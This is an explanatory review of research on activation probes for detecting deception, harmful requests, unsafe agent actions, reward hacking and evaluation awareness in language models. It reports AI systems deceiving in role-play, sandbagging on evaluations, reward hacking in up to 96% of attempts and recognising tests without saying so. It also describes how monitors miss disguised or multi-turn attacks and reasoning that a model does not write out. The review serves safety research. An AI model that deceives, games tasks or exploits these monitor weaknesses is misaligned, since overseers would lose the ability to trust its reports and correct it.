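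The evidence that the model uses these directions is less clear. Marks and Tegmark pushed activations along each direction while the model labelled translations as true or false, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. But the difference-of-means direction between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor detector of truth. Truth and probability also had a correlation of 0.95 in these statements, so much of the effect might come from making a translation seem more or less probable.

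Marks and Tegmark limited their claims to whether a statement is factual. They excluded deception, such as insincerely saying "I like that plan", and wrong answers given on request. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to other formats.

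### Why deception has no easy label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To label a response as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

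Simple habits can also mislead people. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner or may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is probably acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which could be a plan to evade the monitor or just a learned habit of harsher wording.

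Role-play also casts doubt on whether the models in these experiments are really lying. Models in their default assistant role have rarely deceived people in experiments, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages it. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". This reads like fiction, and a novelist whose character lies isn't deceiving the reader. When asked who had probably written such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues concede that asking such questions may make a model suspicious. Gemini's description of its posture is better evidence that it treated the scenario as fiction, because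 nobody had asked it about realism.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Gemini's prompt identified it as Qwen, a Chinese model, the team found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a MASK character, a single request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore be sincere, although a researcher who knows which model is running would label it a lie.

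Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to find out what it believes in each context. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but those labels would count any deception the model doesn't write about as honest, and a probe trained on them might only learn to recognise talk of deceiving. They could train a model to lie, but this may produce only a reflex. They could use deception that arises in ordinary tasks, but it can be even harder to label than the staged kind. Finally, they could train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but nobody could show that it had without clear examples of strategic deception.

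### Probes trained on deception itself

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and others, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained probes on examples of honesty and deception instead of plain facts. One training set pairs the same scientific facts with an instruction to be honest in one class and dishonest in the other, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Another uses short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. A third contains a single contrast, between the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

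The tests were less artificial than the training data. In one, a model acting as a trading bot receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Another test was for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and reports that logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated conversations. The methods differed less at distinguishing deceptive from honest responses. The probes performed well in several settings, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that they weren't robust enough to be the only defence.

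Smith and colleagues question the trading test because the prompt names the bot Alpha and gives it an elaborate character. The model may be deceiving its manager or playing a bot that does.

A monitor that checks many conversations must raise very few false alarms, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases under that constraint. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for agents that falsify information. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it processed transcripts from Gemini agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts containing falsification. When the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms, it caught 18.9%.

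*Did You Lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) addresses part of the labelling problem. The team trained 13 models to lie, then checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they held the intended hidden beliefs and applied them to new tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that many earlier models trained to lie fail this check, which makes results based on them hard to interpret.

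The team also used prompts to encourage lies from 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors were better at detecting these lies in more capable models. Apollo's probe, the team's own probe and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, had an advantage because the team had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs.

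### Eight earlier probes and fifteen characters

In September 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 questions, once as the default assistant and once in character. The models wrote the false answers themselves, whereas the historical role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the statements.

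The paper counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther on request is lying, even if it deceives nobody. The paper uses this definition because the user reads the same false content whatever the motive. The definition also gives researchers a label they can check, but the test provides little evidence about whether probes can detect an intention to deceive.

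In the first version of the test, every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second version prevents this by putting both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. For example, a conspiracy theorist's prompt might precede either a claim that the Moon landing was staged or the assistant's answer that it was real.

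The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether a probe confuses truth with following instructions. One prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. All figures are AUROCs, and a figure below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones.

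| Training data | Own prompts, Llama 3.3 70B | Character's prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | Character's prompt, Gemma 3 27B | Character's prompt, Gemma 4 31B | Instruction test, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Simple statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Zou) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
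| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no (MacDiarmid) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
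| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Simple statements in chat format, plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on simple statements performed close to chance on Llama's characters. Adapting it to chat helped a lot, mostly because the probe was then applied to the marker at the end of the answer instead of the last word. But on Gemma 4, even the adapted probe usually ranked the false answer as more truthful than the true one when both followed a character's prompt.

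The new probe is trained on this data plus one more kind of example. For instance, a system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled as true and "No" as false. The false answer is now both obedient and more likely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a sign of truth. Training on only the city and translation statements, without chemistry, worked equally well on Llama.

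The good results on characters held in all three models, and they reflect real transfer from simple facts because the training data contain no flat-earthers or physicians. The perfect score on the instruction test is less impressive because the new examples were designed to remove exactly that shortcut. An answer in the wrong kind of bracket is also faulty, so a probe that detects whether an answer is right in every respect would fail the instruction test even if it didn't track obedience itself.

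Obedience can't fully explain the earlier failures. Cundy's probe had the lowest score on the instruction test but was the best of the earlier probes on Llama's characters under the shared prompt. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.99 on the instruction test and on two others, which checked for reliance on likelihood and on a character's private beliefs. But it scored only 0.17 on the characters. The paper concludes that there are probably other undiscovered confusions.

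The true and false answers also differ in tone. One might cite "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while another begins with "It's obvious that". A text-only baseline would show how much such wording helps to tell them apart. The new probe was weakest on fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.69 in Gemma 3 for a wizard from Harry Potter. The test covers short answers to single questions, so it doesn't show whether the repair would work in a long conversation or when a model lies for a purpose of its own.

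### Deceptive characters as coordinates

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and uses characters to find the directions that matter. Its main experiments use Llama-3.2-3B and have these steps:

1. The model plays eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist, and a default assistant. All of them answer ten questions about whether to disclose awkward information.
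2. Average each character's activations over its answers and find the directions along which these averages vary most, as Lu and colleagues did with their role vectors.
3. Project the activations from a labelled deception dataset onto the top three directions, which leaves three numbers per example.
4. Train a logistic regression on those three numbers and test it on the other datasets.

The first direction cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group. This direction did better than chance on unseen datasets even without further training. Probes restricted to three directions transferred better than ordinary probes for most pairs of training and test datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred badly. The restricted probes sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the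 same dataset.

An ordinary probe had to fit thousands of weights to between 120 and 599 training examples, so almost any sensible restriction on the probe might have helped. The paper therefore compares its method with a random direction and with the main directions of variation in each dataset. These are the right controls, but the paper tests only two small Llama models. It is also inconsistent about whether the larger model's directions came from its own answers or from the smaller model's.

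All five deception datasets came from earlier research, and they have the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues describe. They include instructed lies and role-play, and directions built from role-play may therefore be good mainly at detecting deception that a prompt has staged. Another of the datasets presents a multiple-choice question about viruses and warns that a correct answer would help the user make a weapon. In an earlier version of this dataset, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it was hardly deceiving the user.

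### Choosing which directions a probe may use

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) ask whether probes fail on new data because the activations lack the necessary information or because training picks the wrong directions. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on Apollo's role-play scenarios and tested them on sandbagging and on two versions of the insider-trading test, Report and Confirm.

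The 100 main directions of the role-play data contained the necessary information. When the activations were compressed to those directions, probes trained on the test datasets reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 on held-out examples. Probes trained on role-play did much worse on Report and on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars searched for better directions by starting with none and repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the role-play probe's score on labelled test data. The search usually stopped after 8 to 15 directions. It shows what scores are possible, but it can't be used for new kinds of deception because it needs labels from the test setting.

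The practical alternative used no test data. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each direction, described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. No direction scored above 6 in either of two runs, and the final probe used the 19 that scored 6 in both.

| Test dataset | All directions | 19 directions chosen from descriptions | Directions chosen with test labels |
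|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing directions by their descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain on Report but only 25% on sandbagging. On Confirm, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. The 19 directions with the greatest variation did much worse on Report and sandbagging than the 19 chosen by description, so the improvement didn't come just from using fewer directions. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help either.

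These results support the claim that an ordinary probe relies too much on features specific to its training data. They don't establish a single set of directions for deception, because the search with test labels chose a different set for each dataset, and only five directions appeared in more than one set. The experiments used only one model, one layer and one source of training data, and nobody has yet tested the 19 directions on deception outside Apollo's datasets.

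### Which failures are specific to deception?

A truth probe that detects association, likelihood or obedience instead makes the same kind of error as a probe for a restaurant's service whose score is affected by the food. In both cases, balanced training data reduced the error once someone had identified the unwanted attribute. Poor transfer to new formats isn't specific to deception either, since place probes failed on continents missing from their training data.

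Whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker, whereas Lisbon's latitude is the same whichever character a model plays. "The Earth is flat" may be a lie when the model speaks as the assistant but sincere when it plays a flat-earther. Researchers have to decide whose beliefs count before they can label the sentence, and a probe that tracks the character's beliefs may be wrong under one definition but correct under another. The label also depends on intention, so two identical denials can need different labels if only one is meant to deceive.

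Lies may also share no signal that a probe could detect. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, a move that opens a line of attack for another piece. A chess program can play many discovered attacks without representing the idea, because it finds each one through an ordinary search for good moves. Lies might similarly arise from many separate causes. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite like the chess program, but the example shows that a probe could fail even with perfect labels.

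The sharp drop on models trained to lie fits this possibility, since a detector that works on prompted lies may depend on signals that only the prompt produces. The drop could also mean that training changed how the models represent a lie, in which case a probe trained on such models might still work. Distinguishing these explanations requires a probe that transfers between models trained to lie in different ways, and a separate check of what those models believe.

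## How do probes for safety concepts perform in realistic use?

Many safety concepts are easier to label than deception because they concern what a user asks for or what an agent does, which researchers can usually judge from the text. Realistic use is still difficult because inputs can be a million tokens long, harmful ones are rare, and people who want to misuse a model disguise their requests. A probe also has to compete with a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it.

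### Conversations with a lot at stake

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical or investment decisions. They used GPT-4o to generate situations and then write user messages for each in varying tones, lengths and languages. They discarded ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "trivial". They fitted the probes to layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

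The probes differed in how they combined the tokens, and the three best used every token, either as a plain average or with some weighted more heavily. Probes on the last token alone did poorly throughout. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the text, but the largest prompted models did better. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

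The probe needed about a million times less computation, because Llama had already produced the activations while answering the user. Training on as few as 32 examples from the target dataset improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The team didn't fine-tune the competing language models on the same examples, so this comparison favours the probe.

Hand-written tests showed that the probe relied on some shortcuts. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe's results on the test data partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although human labels on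 a sample mostly matched GPT-4o's.

### Attacks buried in long prompts

The itinerary diluted the harmful request with only one harmless sentence, but a programmer's prompt to Gemini, Google's main language model, can contain several whole code repositories. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

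Suppose a probe gives each of an attack's 100 tokens a score of 10 and each of the other 900,000 tokens a score of −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the maximum instead gives 10 and detects the attack, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

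The Google DeepMind team's compromise slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σ aⱼ sⱼ / Σ aⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is its learned weight. A single stray token now has less influence, but a short attack can still fill a window. The full probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then adds up several such scores. The table shows how the designs performed. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story.

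| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Same, using maximum scores after training | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
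| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The windows and training on long prompts both largely solved the problem of length, but training on long prompts took 22 times the resources. Neither method solved the problem of disguise. The window probe missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and over two fifths of the rewritten ones. The probe in the third row has low miss rates, but it flags nearly half of all harmless long prompts.

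Kramár and colleagues combined each monitor's error rates into one figure, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The window probe scored 2.64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%. The paper says that one variant of the window probe beat all the language models, but the results table gives that variant 2.50%, which is worse than both Gemini models. The uncertainties are wide, so it is fairer to call the probes comparable to the language models than better. The probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model, and Google has used these findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

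### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful exchanges are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most of a probe's flags wrong. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of the harmful ones while flagging 1% of the rest. The probe would flag 95 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The lowest rate that Kramár and colleagues measured on ordinary short prompts was 0.1%.

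A second check can make the flags useful. Suppose a language model reads the 10,094 flagged exchanges and confirms 90% of the harmful ones. The share of confirmed exchanges that are harmful then depends on how many of the probe's false alarms the model also confirms.

| Stage | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
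| After a check that confirms 1% of the false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After a check that confirms 14% of the false alarms | 86 | 1,400 | 6% |

In both cases the expensive model reads only about 1% of the traffic. But the checker may raise false alarms more often on exchanges the probe has flagged than on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous breach worked. If the probe's false alarms are mostly such questions, the third row is more realistic than the second. The checker also can't catch the five harmful exchanges that the probe missed.

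Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a combined system could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap here too. When attacks are very rare, the upper threshold has to be extremely strict, because nothing checks the prompts above it.

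McKenzie and colleagues instead had a language model score the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and the model's scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read 40% of the conversations, the combination did as well as that model reading all of them. However, half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in ten thousand were harmful, the median one would be plainly harmless, and this rule would send the wrong conversations to the language model.

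### Harm that depends on what an agent was allowed to do

An agent's action can be harmful even when no single message looks harmful. If a user asks an agent only to review an invoice, paying it is unsafe, even if the vendor and the amount are correct. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) examined how guard models handle such cases. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

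One study used pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and an identical final action. In the unsafe version, the description of the tool the agent called was missing some information. The outputs of three guard models rated the unsafe version as less safe no more often than chance. But a difference-of-means probe on the guards' own activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and the same method ranked up to 98% correctly in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the probe's accuracy fell close to chance.

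That control shows that the direction responds to the tool in use, but the direction may represent "the agent called a poorly documented tool" rather than danger, since both fit the results equally well. Either way, the guards clearly failed, because their activations contained information that their verdicts didn't reflect.

Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on six collections of labelled agent transcripts. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. On balanced data, random guessing scores about 50 and labelling every transcript safe scores 33. The multi-layer probe in the table combines selected numbers from every layer. AgentDoG, the best of the guards, received no new training in either test.

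| Monitor | Trained on part of every collection | Tested on a collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer probe, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Multi-layer probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The probes' lead in the first column mostly disappears in the second, where the plain Llama probe does worse than the guard. Much of the lead therefore comes from training on transcripts like those in the test. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-4B on the same data gave a score of 84.2, between the linear and the multi-layer probe, which supports this reading. A developer who knows what the transcripts will look like can get most of the benefit of fine-tuning from a probe with 5,121 adjustable numbers that trains in about a sixth of the time.

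These probes save much less computation in use than the high-stakes probe because they need a separate small model to process the transcript instead of using the agent's own activations. The method therefore also works for agents whose activations are unavailable, such as GPT-4o. It took 40 milliseconds per transcript, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for another guard, Qwen3Guard, which has to write a longer verdict.

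### One direction for everything unsafe?

The direction for unsafe tool use was almost perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content, and each was worse at ranking the other's pairs. By contrast, in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report that a single direction in one layer separates safe from unsafe concepts. They tested this in eight domains, including law, finance and code, and in 16 languages other than English. Their tasks included detecting toxicity and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will process.

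The two findings are compatible. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each kind of harm, and let the probe be w = d₁ + d₂. Moving an activation by a along d₁ raises the score by

w · (a d₁) = a,

and moving it by a along d₂ raises the score by the same amount. One probe direction can therefore detect both kinds of harm even though the model represents them separately. But a probe trained only on harmful content would learn d₁ and miss unsafe tool use entirely. Success with a single direction is no reason to expect the probe to detect kinds of harm that were missing from its training data.

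### Cheating on tasks and recognising tests

Some safety concepts, such as reward hacking, concern the model's own conduct during a task. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the developer wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on which of three open models and three agent benchmarks was used. These rates may include some attempts in which a model considered a shortcut without taking it, because the paper's examples include reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a remembered solution.

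Goodfire computed a difference-of-means direction from simple, artificial code examples and looked for ordinary web texts that scored highly on it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These texts have little in common with the training code except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction seems to represent something fairly general. But because the texts are only about cheating, a monitor based on this direction might flag an agent that discusses a shortcut and rejects it.

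Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cheating that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. False alarms are less of a problem because cheating is so common. If half of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, a probe that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest makes 475 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so about 99% of its flags are correct.

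A model's written reasoning may also omit that the model has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with what six open models wrote. The probe was a difference of means computed from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, it separated real user messages from questions in the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUROC above 0.7, but at some layers it did worse than chance.

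The models rarely mentioned being tested. A language model graded the responses and gave at least 93.9% of them the lowest score, meaning no sign of awareness. The probe's score barely predicted which prompts would lead to such a mention, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no greater than for random directions. Having so few mentions limits how high the correlation could have been. Still, pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side made the models mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

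Heidari and colleagues infer that models can represent a test without mentioning it. But this probe, like earlier ones for evaluation awareness, may have responded to the format of the prompts. An AUROC slightly above 0.7 is also too low for a monitor that judges individual conversations.

### Moving a probe to a new model

Developers replace their models often, and a probe's weights fit only the model that produced its training activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explain when a probe should carry over. They prove that if two models give every possible next token the same score on every input, their last-layer activations are related by

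h′ = A h + b,

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector, provided that the activations and output vectors use all the available dimensions. Any linear probe on h then has an exact counterpart on h′. Real models only partly agree, and most probes read middle layers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer in practice. Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept most of their accuracy when moved with linear maps, but they covered only truthfulness and sentiment.

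Lee and Kondor tested safety probes with a method that needs no labels from the new model:

1. Train a set of 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, covering toxicity, jailbreaks, sentiment and several kinds of harm. Together they use at most 11 directions of its activations.
2. Run the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts.
3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts, from the new model's activations, where the old model's activations lie along those directions.
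4. Apply the old probes to the predicted positions.

The table gives AUROCs. The control is a model with random weights.

| Concept | Original Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
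| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment probe transferred almost perfectly to every model. But the jailbreak probe lost nearly two thirds of its above-chance score in Mistral, and a good deal of it even in a Qwen model of the same size specialised for code. The two probes had scored nearly the same on the original model, so a high score there doesn't predict a high score after transfer.

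Restricting the map to the probes' own directions gives some warning of failure. A held-out probe for privacy violations had only 1.4% of its direction in the space spanned by a smaller set of eight probes. It reached an AUROC of about 0.68 when transferred with the restricted map, and 0.93 to 0.95 with a map of the whole activation. Lee and Kondor count the higher score as a risk, because nobody without labels could have known that the transfer had worked. The whole-activation map still worked better for this concept, so a developer who can label even a small test set has reason to try both.

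These experiments moved probes between different models, but a developer often needs to move one between training stages of the same model. Heidari and colleagues provide some evidence on this by building the evaluation-awareness direction separately at each published stage of Olmo 3. The directions found after the first round of fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with those found after later preference and reasoning training, but only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one with the base model's direction. An old probe may therefore keep working much better after late training than after the step from base model to assistant, though the team didn't test one stage's probe on the next.

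Developers need to check a probe's threshold each time they move the probe, because a new model can shift all the scores without changing their order. They can reset the false-alarm rate using ordinary traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless, but they need labelled attacks to measure how many the probe still catches.

### How far developers rely on these monitors

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic also uses a probe first and then a language model. Anthropic's probes check for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They read all layers and cover both the user's message and the response, while Google's read one layer and cover only the prompt. Both systems target misuse by people, and neither addresses the risk that training a model against a probe makes the probe less reliable.

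Monitors that read text can miss reasoning that a model doesn't write out, and this weakness is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that monitors based on activations have become more urgent. Anthropic already runs some in production, built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
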